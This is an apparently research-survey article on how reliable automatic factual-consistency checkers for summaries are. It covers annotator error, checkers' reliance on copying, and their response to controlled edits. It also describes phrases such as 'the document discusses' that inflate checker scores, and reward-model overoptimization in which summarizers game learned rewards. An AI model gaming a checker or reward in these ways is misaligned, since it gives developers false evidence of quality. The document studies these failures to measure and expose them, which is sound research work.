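For the last column, an annotator reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Most of these sentences were wrong, so some summaries labelled faithful contain errors. But this doesn't show that annotators average, because labels would also depend on the number of errors if annotators applied the strict rule but overlooked half of all errors. They would then pass half of the summaries with one error and an eighth of those with three.

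Interpreting the correlations requires an assumption about the models' own mistakes, because the minimum is as sensitive to false alarms here as it was in SummaC. One false alarm lowers a faithful three-sentence summary's minimum score to 0 but its average only to 0.67, so the average could correlate better than the minimum even if every annotator followed the strict rule.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of the task, this cannot happen if the error rate per sentence is below a certain limit. The limit is 17.5% for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 32.2% for the rest of LLM-AggreFact, and 50% for the other two benchmarks. To estimate the actual rates, an annotator labelled the sentences of 100 summaries. All the estimates were below the limits, but they are imprecise. The paper states that the confidence intervals are below the limits too, but in its own figures, all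 five intervals for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries extend above 17.5%.

The two benchmarks with the most consistent results have other problems. HaluEval labels human-written reference summaries "faithful" and deliberately distorted summaries generated by ChatGPT "unfaithful", so no annotator judged either kind. In the rest of LLM-AggreFact, 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments or unclear, which left only 28 for estimating the error rates.

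A follow-up test within single sentences used labels that people had given. A model split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets into smaller claims. For all five models on both datasets, the human label for each sentence correlated better with the average verdict on its claims than with the minimum, but the researchers did not estimate the models' error rates on these claims. The researchers also reviewed ten sentences per dataset that people had passed but all five models had faulted, and confirmed only four errors in one dataset and five in the other.

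One of the confirmed errors resembles the bridge example. The source reported a recommendation to approve a term sheet, but the summary said the city would provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that annotators average. If they often do, a checker that averages its sentence scores will agree with people better than a stricter one, which might be partly why SummaC did better with the average than with the minimum.

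### Long and subtle texts

When errors are subtle, the labels depend heavily on who assigns them. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 summaries by GPT and Claude models of amateur short stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%.

The researchers then had three freelancers label every sentence. The freelancers agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.85, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. But the share fell to 37.5% when the researchers also counted errors that they had found themselves and errors that a separate group had found with suggestions from GPT-4. The freelancers had caught only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. In one story, a man rejects a woman and his husband insults her. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions noticed that the summary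 says the same man did both.

Incomplete labels can also make an automatic checker look almost as good as an expert. Against the freelancers' labels, the best checker had a balanced accuracy of 67% and the researchers 69%. Against the merged labels, the figures were 65% and 86%. The merged labels favour the researchers, who helped to create them, but under the freelancers' labels, some real errors that the researchers found were counted as false alarms.

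Whole books pose a different problem, because few people have read any particular book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired people who had already read the books to judge 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 of them. Annotating each book took about 11 hours and cost $200, and only two books had a second annotator. On the 115 claims that both annotators judged, they agreed 91.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.62 because most claims were faithful and the two would have agreed on about 77% by chance.

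Annotators also gave both versions the same label for each of the 46 claims that appeared in different words in two summaries of the same book. This suggests they judged consistently, but an annotator who misremembered the plot may have made the same mistake both times. Their quotations often gave too little context for anyone who hadn't read the book to check the label, so the labels for 24 of the 26 books depend on one reader's judgement.

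### Checking labels with models

Using language models to find bad labels misses mistakes that the models share with the annotator. Suppose an annotator passes "Work will begin in May" in the bridge example, and every model does too. Nobody will review the claim, so the wrong label will stay. This could easily happen, because checkers tend to miss errors that copy the source's wording, and people may overlook them for the same reason.

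Seo and colleagues did not review claims on which all four models agreed with the label, and their screening step discarded about 350 claims on which at least one model disagreed. Ding and colleagues used a similar procedure to check their own labels, but left out the screening step because it caused them to miss label errors. The 1,749 claims therefore probably contain more than 117 wrong labels.

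The models could also have swayed the reviewers. Seo and colleagues' reviewers read a model's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. They rejected the model's reasoning in 68 cases. But in Subbiah and colleagues' study, the group given GPT-4's suggestions wrongly judged about 15 of the 36 faithful summaries to be unfaithful.

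Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided this second problem. Four models relabelled 640 examples from four of the datasets in *TRUE*. Where the new and original labels differed, two researchers judged the example without seeing either label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, including 17% of those for Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries.

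This is stronger evidence that the labels contain many errors, but the researchers still kept every original label that matched the models' answer. Each correction therefore turned an apparent mistake by the group of models into a correct answer, so the group's accuracy could only rise. The AUC of GPT-4, one of the four models, rose from 0.81 to 0.93, and some of that gain comes from the procedure.

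*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes another check, in which people reviewed errors suggested by a model. Of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. Two annotators agreed on 88% of a sample of 150 examples, so the errors are probably real, but their agreement doesn't show which errors the model missed.

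To find errors that models and labels share, people have to label a random sample without help from models. Zhang and colleagues' study included a small sample of this kind, with 100 summaries. The annotator found both good and bad sentences in 28% of a sample of 25 CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while the models found both in only 14% of the full set of these summaries. The researchers concluded that the models were missing subtle errors.

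Independent labels can also be used to estimate how many errors everyone missed. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, the researchers found 24 (69%) of the 35 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had found. If the two groups' misses were independent, the 43 unfaithful summaries that the researchers found in all would also be about 69% of the true total, which would then be about 63. The two groups found 54 between them, and the group with GPT-4's suggestions found six more. The true total could be higher than 63, since an error that one group misses is probably harder for the other to see. This calculation doesn't work for Seo and colleagues' 1,749 claims, because the reviewers looked only at claims where a model had disagreed with the label.

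## Do checkers detect errors or surface resemblance?

A checker's ratings can match people's even if it doesn't detect errors. Summaries that copy long passages from the source are usually faithful, so the ratings of a program that only measures copying will often match those of a careful reader. To test whether a checker detects errors, researchers need summaries that copy heavily but contain errors, or that copy little but are accurate. They have found some in existing data and made others by editing.

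### Copying ranks systems as well as trained checkers do

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared trained checkers with two simple measures of copying. *Coverage* is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source. *Density* is the average length of the copied passage to which each word belongs. The faulty bridge summary copies passages of four words ("The council approved the"), one word ("repair") and five words ("Work will begin in May"), so its density is

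$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 1 \times 1 + 5 \times 5}{10} = 4.2.$$

The faithful version, "Councillors backed mending the bridge, starting in May should state money arrive", copies only "the bridge", "in May" and "state". Its density is 0.75, so anyone who relied on density would choose the wrong summary.

The researchers took human ratings of 16 summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and counted how many of the 120 possible pairs each measure put in the same order as people did:

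| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's method with a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, density did slightly better than FactCC, by about three pairs, and DAE, by about one. In the last column, which covers systems with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, all three did worse than chance. The system that copied more was usually the one people rated lower, and the trained checkers tended to make the same mistake as density.

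All the systems in this group have ratings between 4.5 and 5, so the human ranking is uncertain and the exact percentages may not mean much. But these were the best abstractive systems of the time, and the checkers would not have helped a developer choose between them.

The checkers' scores for individual summaries also correlated more strongly with copying, measured by density, than with human ratings. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, and DAE's had 0.76 and 0.38. This comparison is a little unfair to the checkers, because human ratings contain noise that density doesn't, and noise lowers the correlation.

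The last two rows of the table give better evidence. Durmus and colleagues trained a model on FactCC's rule-made examples and also trained it to predict density from the same internal representation it used to judge consistency. They reversed the training signal from this second task, so the shared part of the model learned to discard information about density. The correlation with density fell to 0.28. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 59.2% on the abstractive, faithful systems, and it also rose over all pairs.

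The two models differ only in this extra step, so reliance on copying must have caused many of the first model's mistakes. But 59.2% is not much better than chance. Removing a misleading cue forced the model to use other information, but FactCC's training data apparently didn't contain enough of it.

### When surface features point the wrong way

Ramprasad and Wallace extended this kind of test to newer checkers in the final, November 2025 version of their paper. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, so it could not check any facts. The features were shared word pairs, shared names, similarity between sentences, the proportion of new words and sentences, and how much shorter the summary is than the source.

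They then ran the network on other datasets. They put the examples with the least confident fifth of its predictions in a "medium" group, and called the rest "easy" if the network was right and "hard" if it was wrong. A hard example might be a faithful summary in new wording, or an unfaithful one that copies nearly all its wording from the source.

All six checkers had their highest AUC on the easy examples. For QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, AUC fell sharply even on the medium ones. It dropped less there for UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, but they also did poorly on the hard examples.

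The drop is consistent with a reliance on surface features, but it has two other possible causes. Faithful paraphrases may be harder to verify, for people as well as programs, and wrong labels may collect in the hard group. Suppose that 7% of the labels are wrong and the network predicts the true answer 70% of the time. Of 100 examples, it will contradict about 28 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, so about 15% of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels. Only 3% of its apparent successes will have wrong labels. A perfect checker would therefore score 97% on the apparent successes and 85% on the apparent mistakes.

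Controlled edits avoid most of this trouble. A researcher makes one change to a summary, knowing how it affects the facts, and compares the checker's scores before and after. Such tests can separate three failures that a single accuracy figure combines: missing a real error, changing the score after a harmless edit, and raising the score for irrelevant text.

### Missing real errors

The method dates from the first years of factual consistency research. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one to three errors into human-written reference summaries. They argued that a valid score should fall as the number of errors rises, for every type of error and text. They also argued that a summary with errors should score between a correct summary and an unrelated one, and that the scores should agree with human judgement.

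A summary's ROUGE-1 score against its source should fall as errors are added, but on BBC summaries it rose from 10.6 to 10.9 after three errors that did not involve names. The score from FEQA, a question-answering checker, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three errors in names, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds.

A metric that does well on such edits may still do poorly in practice. On 250 machine-written BBC summaries, FEQA's scores barely correlated with the errors people had marked. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that inserting errors is a good way to expose weak metrics, but that researchers still need human labels to confirm the strong ones.

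In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) looked at 140 of FactCC's mistakes and wrote rules to produce more examples of the most common kinds. They applied four rules to six sets of claims, which gave 24 test sets. One rule replaced a verb or adjective with its opposite, such as changing "to commence" to "to end" in a claim about guests waiting for a show.

FactCC correctly judged 86% of the unedited claims in its test set. It correctly judged 87% after edits to names, 55% after edits to numbers, and 13% after a word was replaced with its antonym. FactCC's training data contains swapped names and numbers but no antonym swaps, and the numerical edits in the test included harder ones, such as "two years before 2021" in place of "in 2019". An entailment model based on RoBERTa did no better with antonyms. It correctly judged 93% of sentences taken directly from the source,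 but 12% of such sentences after one word was replaced with its antonym.

More varied training data fixed much of this. When the researchers added about 35,000 edited examples to half of FactCC's original data, its detection rate for antonyms on the same test set rose from 9% to 80%. A checker can evidently learn to detect a single changed word if its training includes changes of that type.

But one of the four rules could teach a checker to miss the bridge error. It deletes clauses and prepositional phrases and labels the result as supported, on the assumption that leaving out a detail doesn't make a sentence false. It would shorten "Work will begin in May if the state releases funds" to "Work will begin in May" and label that as supported. The researchers checked 50 examples of each type and found more than 90% of the labels correct, so such cases may be uncommon. However, the edited examples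 made FactCC more lenient, raising the share of these shortened claims that it passed on its own test set from 86% to 97%.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested the opposite change, from wrong to right. They used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not meaningfully improve after the corrections, but the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently scored the corrected version higher.

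LLM judges look less impressive in a test closer to the bridge example. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers then made small edits to the claims. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more definite by removing "may" or a stated condition. A third group changed only the format, style or word order.

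Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed. They turned each judge's graded score into a verdict using a cut-off that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. This made the judges comparable, because a judge that changes its verdict more often looks better on real edits but worse on harmless ones.

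| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Use a stronger quantifier, such as "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
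| Change the word order | No | 8.4% |
| Change the style | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Their stability was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would detect an overstatement. All seven were better at detecting when a claim had been made broader than when it had been made more definite.

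Removing a condition is the bridge error, and the judges missed it more than half the time. People found it much easier to spot. A majority confirmed that 33 of 35 such edits strengthened the claim, though they had the advantage of seeing both versions side by side. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the overstatements, but it would also have counted more changes after harmless edits. The judges had to decide whether a claim was overstated, and they might do better with a prompt that asked strictly whether the source supports each detail.

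LLM judges may also have trouble telling how serious an error is. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, made four increasingly wrong versions of correct answers to general questions. In an answer about American independence, the mildest version moved the date from July 4 to August 5, and the worst also replaced British rule with Spanish rule. Metrics that split the answer into claims tracked the increasing severity better than LLM judges did. The experiments, run in 2025, compared answers with a reference answer instead of a source document, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

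### Reacting to harmless changes

A benign edit should barely change a checker's score. Ramprasad and Wallace had a GPT-4 model make benign edits to summaries, such as reordering sentences, simplifying them, replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing the whole summary. They compared the resulting score changes with those from the human corrections.

SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were especially sensitive to the benign edits, and for some checkers a change of style affected the score more than a correction of fact. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded with a negation, even though its meaning stayed the same. One such edit changed a sentence saying that an author was mistaken about the date of a test to say that the author did not realize the expected date was wrong. The GPT-4o-mini judge also reacted to some negations, but much less.

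These results depend on the edits being harmless, but a language model made them and the two researchers checked only some by hand. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* shows how easily such edits can go wrong. When a model was asked to lengthen claims without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one batch of 46 such edits, a majority of annotators judged that 67% had changed the claim. A filter for those phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still could not agree on whether naming something more precisely counts as a change, so the paper dropped both types of lengthening from its test.

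The same doubt affects the largest study of long documents, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025). The researchers applied seven supposedly benign edits to summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. Most of the six checkers could not process that much text at once, so the researchers retrieved the most similar source sentences and their neighbours for each summary sentence, then combined the scores as SummaC-ZS does.

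The legal summaries produced the largest changes. This table gives the average scores for five of the seven edits:

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
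| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

BARTScore uses the probability that a summarization model would have written the summary. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average by more than a quarter and SummaC-Conv's by more than a third. MiniCheck and UniEval were much steadier, except on the negated summaries, where their scores fell by half. Mujahid and colleagues interpret this drop as a weakness in handling logically equivalent negation.

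The scores may have fallen because the edits introduced errors. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the meaning while adding negations, but in the paper's example it changed "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" to "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". An entailment model classified between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers reply that some sentences can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, which may be true of some sentences but not of this example.

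If most of the negated summaries really were wrong, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave them lower scores. AlignScore's result would then be worrying, because its average score for the story summaries rose slightly after negation, from 0.18 to 0.20. Nobody has labelled these summaries by hand, so the study doesn't show whether most of them were wrong. Its results for paraphrases and simplifications are more reliable, because the entailment model found few contradictions in those summaries.

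### Long documents

The amount of source text that a checker receives can affect its scores more than any of these edits. When Mujahid and colleagues gave AlignScore only the retrieved sentences from the court judgments, the original summaries averaged 0.36. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side raised the average for the same summaries to 0.64. MiniCheck averaged 0.15 on the story summaries with one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.56 on the same summaries with the full document. SummaC's scores hardly changed with more context, presumably because it still compares single sentences.

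The story summaries were written by experts, yet they averaged only 0.18 on AlignScore and 0.13 on SummaC-ZS. People do make mistakes when summarizing long stories, but a threshold chosen on news articles would probably reject most of these summaries, whatever their quality.

The researchers also studied claims that resemble many parts of the source, which they measured by averaging a summary sentence's similarity to every sentence in the document. A high average suggests a general statement that draws on evidence from throughout the text, such as how a character changes over a story, while a low average suggests a specific detail that one passage can confirm.

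For the court judgments, scores fell steadily as this similarity rose, especially for AlignScore and BARTScore. The trend was weaker for the story summaries. It fits the difficulty checkers have with claims whose evidence is spread across several chunks. In the science papers, however, general claims often received higher scores. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers on one topic repeat the same points, so a general claim can match one of them almost exactly.

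Without human labels, we can't rule out that general claims score lower because they are wrong more often than specific ones. The study does show that scores depend on how widely a claim's content is spread through the source. Using the same threshold for a summary full of details and one that states the main themes would therefore be risky.

### Rewarding irrelevant text

The clearest evidence that some checkers respond to surface patterns comes from text with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each checker had scored in its top fifth, and found pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses". They then tested the unfinished sentence "the document discusses", and a longer one along the lines of "The summary entails the information the document discusses".

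Replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average. Appending a phrase to the summary raised them by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. The increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by strong models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models.

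These are some of the individual examples, which the two researchers chose for their large effects. The last column is calculated from the first two:

| Checker | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

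For UniEval and MiniCheck, averaging the sentence scores would fully explain the higher combined score. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is higher than the average, so the phrase must have had some further effect. The more basic fault in all four cases is that an empty phrase scores above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, adding the phrase would change three of the four summaries from failing to passing, and MiniCheck's would still fall just short of passing.

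QuestEval and the GPT-4o-mini judge did not make this mistake, but that counts for little in QuestEval's case because it didn't respond to real corrections either.

One objection is that nobody writes such summaries. Checkers learned from ordinary sentences, and almost any trained model will behave oddly on input unlike its training data. Ramprasad and Wallace accept that their inputs may be unusual, but answer that developers present these checkers as suitable for any pair of document and summary, so it is unclear which inputs would count as abnormal.

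This is a fair answer to broad claims about what a checker measures, but it is less convincing as a warning about everyday use, where few summaries end with an unfinished sentence. The phrases are not entirely artificial, since their main words came from real summaries with high scores, and "The document discusses" is a natural way for a language model to begin. The weakness matters more once a system has a reason to raise its score, because it might find such phrases without anyone looking for them.

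Adding a true but irrelevant sentence from the source is a milder test. Ramprasad and Wallace found that this raised the scores of inconsistent summaries for every checker except QuestEval and the GPT-4o-mini judge, often by as much as correcting the summary did. In the long-document study, it raised the average score in 16 of 18 checker-dataset combinations. An increase is reasonable if the score is meant to estimate how much of the content is supported, as when a checker averages over sentences, but wrong if the score is meant to show whether the summary contains an error, because the error is still there.

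### When a judge's knowledge overrides the source

The GPT-4o-mini judge did best in most of these experiments, but like other large language models, it was trained on many facts about the world and may use them when it should rely on the source. Smaller checkers are less likely to have this weakness.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia with altered versions of the claims and articles. Suppose an article places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and someone rewrites the whole article to place it in Rome. The altered article supports a summary that mentions Rome but not one that mentions Paris, even though the tower really is in Paris. A judge that follows the source should prefer the summary that mentions Rome.

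With the original articles, GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, where the unsupported summary was the true one, it did so in about 3%. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, so a fixed threshold might produce errors in more than 3% of cases.

Other judges have done far worse on a related task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers strictly by a reference answer, and then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For each reference, the model had to accept an answer that matched it and reject one that didn't, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. These are the results for science questions when the new reference was a random answer of the same type:

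| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the mistakes were rejections of answers that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement agreed with what the model already believed, accuracy hardly fell. So the models could follow the instructions, but often failed to when the reference contradicted their knowledge. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. Larger models were not reliably better, though GPT-5 was almost unaffected and reasoning helped Qwen3 a great deal.

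The difference between GPT-4o's collapse and GPT-4o-mini's 3% probably comes more from the tests than from the models. A random replacement can be absurd, such as a person who never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and a model might reasonably take it for a mistake. With more plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1%. An altered Wikipedia article also supports the false claim with several consistent sentences, while a reference answer is only a few words. Finally, Ramprasad and Wallace counted only cases in which the order of two scores was reversed, while Lee and colleagues counted every wrong verdict.

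A third study found hardly any effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn short lists of facts into sentences, using 912 items with true, fictional and false versions. A Kimi model, which the researchers considered the more reliable judge, scored faithfulness 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for the false versions than for the true ones. A DeepSeek judge scored it 0.18 points lower. Even these small differences may be partly deserved, because the models may have made more mistakes when writing about false facts. The judges did not mark down sentences they believed to be false any more than human annotators did.

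The results suggest that the problem is small when a judge compares a text closely with its input, but can be large when the evidence is a bare statement that looks wrong. A judge may pass a claim because it is true, even though the source never mentions it, or flag a claim that correctly repeats an error in the source. These mistakes are most likely in summaries of fiction, outdated documents and other people's false statements.

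### Which checkers show which failure

The three failures are not spread evenly across the types of checker:

| Type of checker | Misses real errors | Reacts to harmless changes | Rewards irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early entailment models and SummaC | Often, including antonyms | Yes, especially in legal text | Yes |
| Question-answering checkers (FEQA, QuestEval) | Often; QuestEval hardly responds to corrections | FEQA often flags summaries that omit details | QuestEval does not |
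| Later trained checkers (UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck) | Less often, but weak on hard examples | AlignScore and UniEval do; MiniCheck mostly with negation | Yes |
| LLM judges | Often, when a claim becomes slightly too strong | Rarely | GPT-4o-mini does not |

There is much less evidence for current models. Of these experiments, only the 2026 study of overstated claims tested a range of recent judges on both edits that introduce errors and edits that don't, and it used scientific claims, not summaries. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides software for running both kinds of test on any LLM judge, which should make such experiments easier to repeat. The best recent result on overriding the source is that GPT-5 was nearly immune, in a test that used short reference answers.

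Neither Ramprasad and Wallace nor Mujahid and colleagues tested the decision models that lead LLM-AggreFact in late 2026. Anyone who plans to use one of these models as a filter should first check whether adding "the document discusses" raises the scores it gives, which is easy to test.

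## What happens when a system is trained or selected to satisfy a checker?

A checker that is good enough to measure how well a summarizer works may not be good enough to train the summarizer or choose its output. A measurement averages the checker's mistakes over whatever summaries the system happens to produce. Training and selection favor summaries with high scores, including some that the checker scored highly by mistake.

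### Choosing the best of several summaries

The simplest way to use a score as a target is to generate several candidate summaries and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a summarizer's candidates are of three kinds:

- 10% contain an error but score high, perhaps because they copy the source's words and drop a condition
- 30% are correct and score high
- 60% are correct but paraphrase the source, and score lower.

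Picking a candidate at random gives an error 10% of the time. Now suppose the system generates eight candidates and picks at random among the top scorers. The chance that at least one of the eight scores high is $1 - 0.6^8$, or 98.3%. Of the high-scoring candidates, 10 in every 40 contain an error. The chance of choosing an error is therefore

$$(1 - 0.6^8) \times \frac{10}{40} = 0.246,$$

or about 25%. Meanwhile the share of chosen summaries with a high score rises from 40% to 98%, so a developer who looked only at the scores would see a great improvement.

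This checker would also be a terrible measurement, since it gives every faulty summary a high score and most correct ones a lower score. But a good checker can fail too. Suppose a second checker gives low scores to 9% of the candidates, all of which contain errors, and medium scores to the 90% that are correct. The last 1% contain errors but get the highest scores, as summaries with certain meaningless phrases did with some real checkers. If the checker flags only low scores, its balanced accuracy is 95%. Selecting the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates yields a faulty summary if at least one candidate is from the 1%, or if all of them are low-scoring errors, so the chance is $1 - 0.99^n + 0.09^n$.

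| Candidates | Errors chosen with the first checker | Errors chosen with the second checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 63.4% |

Using the second checker to pick from a few candidate summaries removes most of the errors. With 11 or more candidates, this does worse than picking at random. A test on ordinary summaries would do little to reveal this problem, because the fault affects only one summary in a hundred.

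Falke and colleagues' early reranking experiment was a small real case of selection that didn't help. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, ran a larger comparison with seven checkers. They sampled several summaries of each article, kept the one that a particular checker scored highest, and then scored the chosen summaries with the other checkers as well. These are the average scores for CNN and Daily Mail articles. CTC measures how well the information in the two texts lines up, and FactGraph also compares graphs of the sentences' meaning:

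| Summaries chosen by | SummaC | CTC | FactCC | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 38.2 | 87.0 | 42.5 | 78.0 |
| SummaC | 52.5 | 89.1 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| CTC | 44.7 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 82.3 |
| FactCC | 42.4 | 88.1 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| FactGraph | 44.0 | 88.5 | 49.1 | 88.6 |

Selecting with any of the four checkers raised all four scores, but each checker's score rose more than twice as much when that checker was used for selection as when any other was. The extra rise is poor evidence of better summaries, and Chaudhury and colleagues sensibly ignored such scores when they compared methods. The rise that all the checkers share is more encouraging, though it could also come from copying, which many checkers reward.

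On BBC articles, selection by one metric hardly improved scores on the others. Selection by FactCC raised the average FactCC score from 32.6 to 45.1, but the average SummaC score rose only from 22.9 to 23.0, and the average score from an entailment model trained on the ANLI dataset rose only from 75.9 to 76.0. Selection by the ANLI model raised its own average to 86.8 and slightly lowered FactCC's.

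The researchers also used checkers to filter a summarizer's training examples. Keeping only examples that FactCC scored well raised the summarizer's FactCC score from 32.6 to 44.5 and its FactGraph score from 19.3 to 24.0, but its ANLI score fell from 75.9 to 66.7. Without human labels, these scores can't establish whether the summaries improved.

### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better and trained a reward model to predict the answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to score well on the reward model. This work is the best-known case of a summarizer trained against an automatic score, although the reward model scored overall quality rather than factual consistency alone.

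For a post $x$ and a summary $y$, the training reward was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the summarizer in training and the original summarizer would write $y$. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original. With a small $\lambda$, the summarizer can move a long way in search of a higher score.

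After moderate training, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate references. But when the researchers weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings levelled off and then fell. Eventually, people liked the summaries with higher scores less than those with lower scores. The paper prints some of the resulting summaries, which are barely grammatical and keep repeating odd phrases such as "stubbornly postponees".

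The researchers also tried choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model, so the better measure was a better target, though selecting for it also eventually stopped improving quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall more exactly. Human ratings are too expensive for thousands of measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those smaller models. The tasks were general instructions, not just summaries.

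They measured how far optimization had moved a model with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. (The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm in the penalty above.) The change in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{selection}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{training}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

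where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the score is worth at first and $\beta$ how quickly that value runs out. For selection, quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha / \beta$. For training, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Choosing the best of $n$ candidates gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so we can express the first formula in terms of the number of candidates. With invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, quality would peak at $d = 1.25$, or about 12 candidates. At $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates, the entire gain in quality would be gone, even though the score used for selection would have kept rising.

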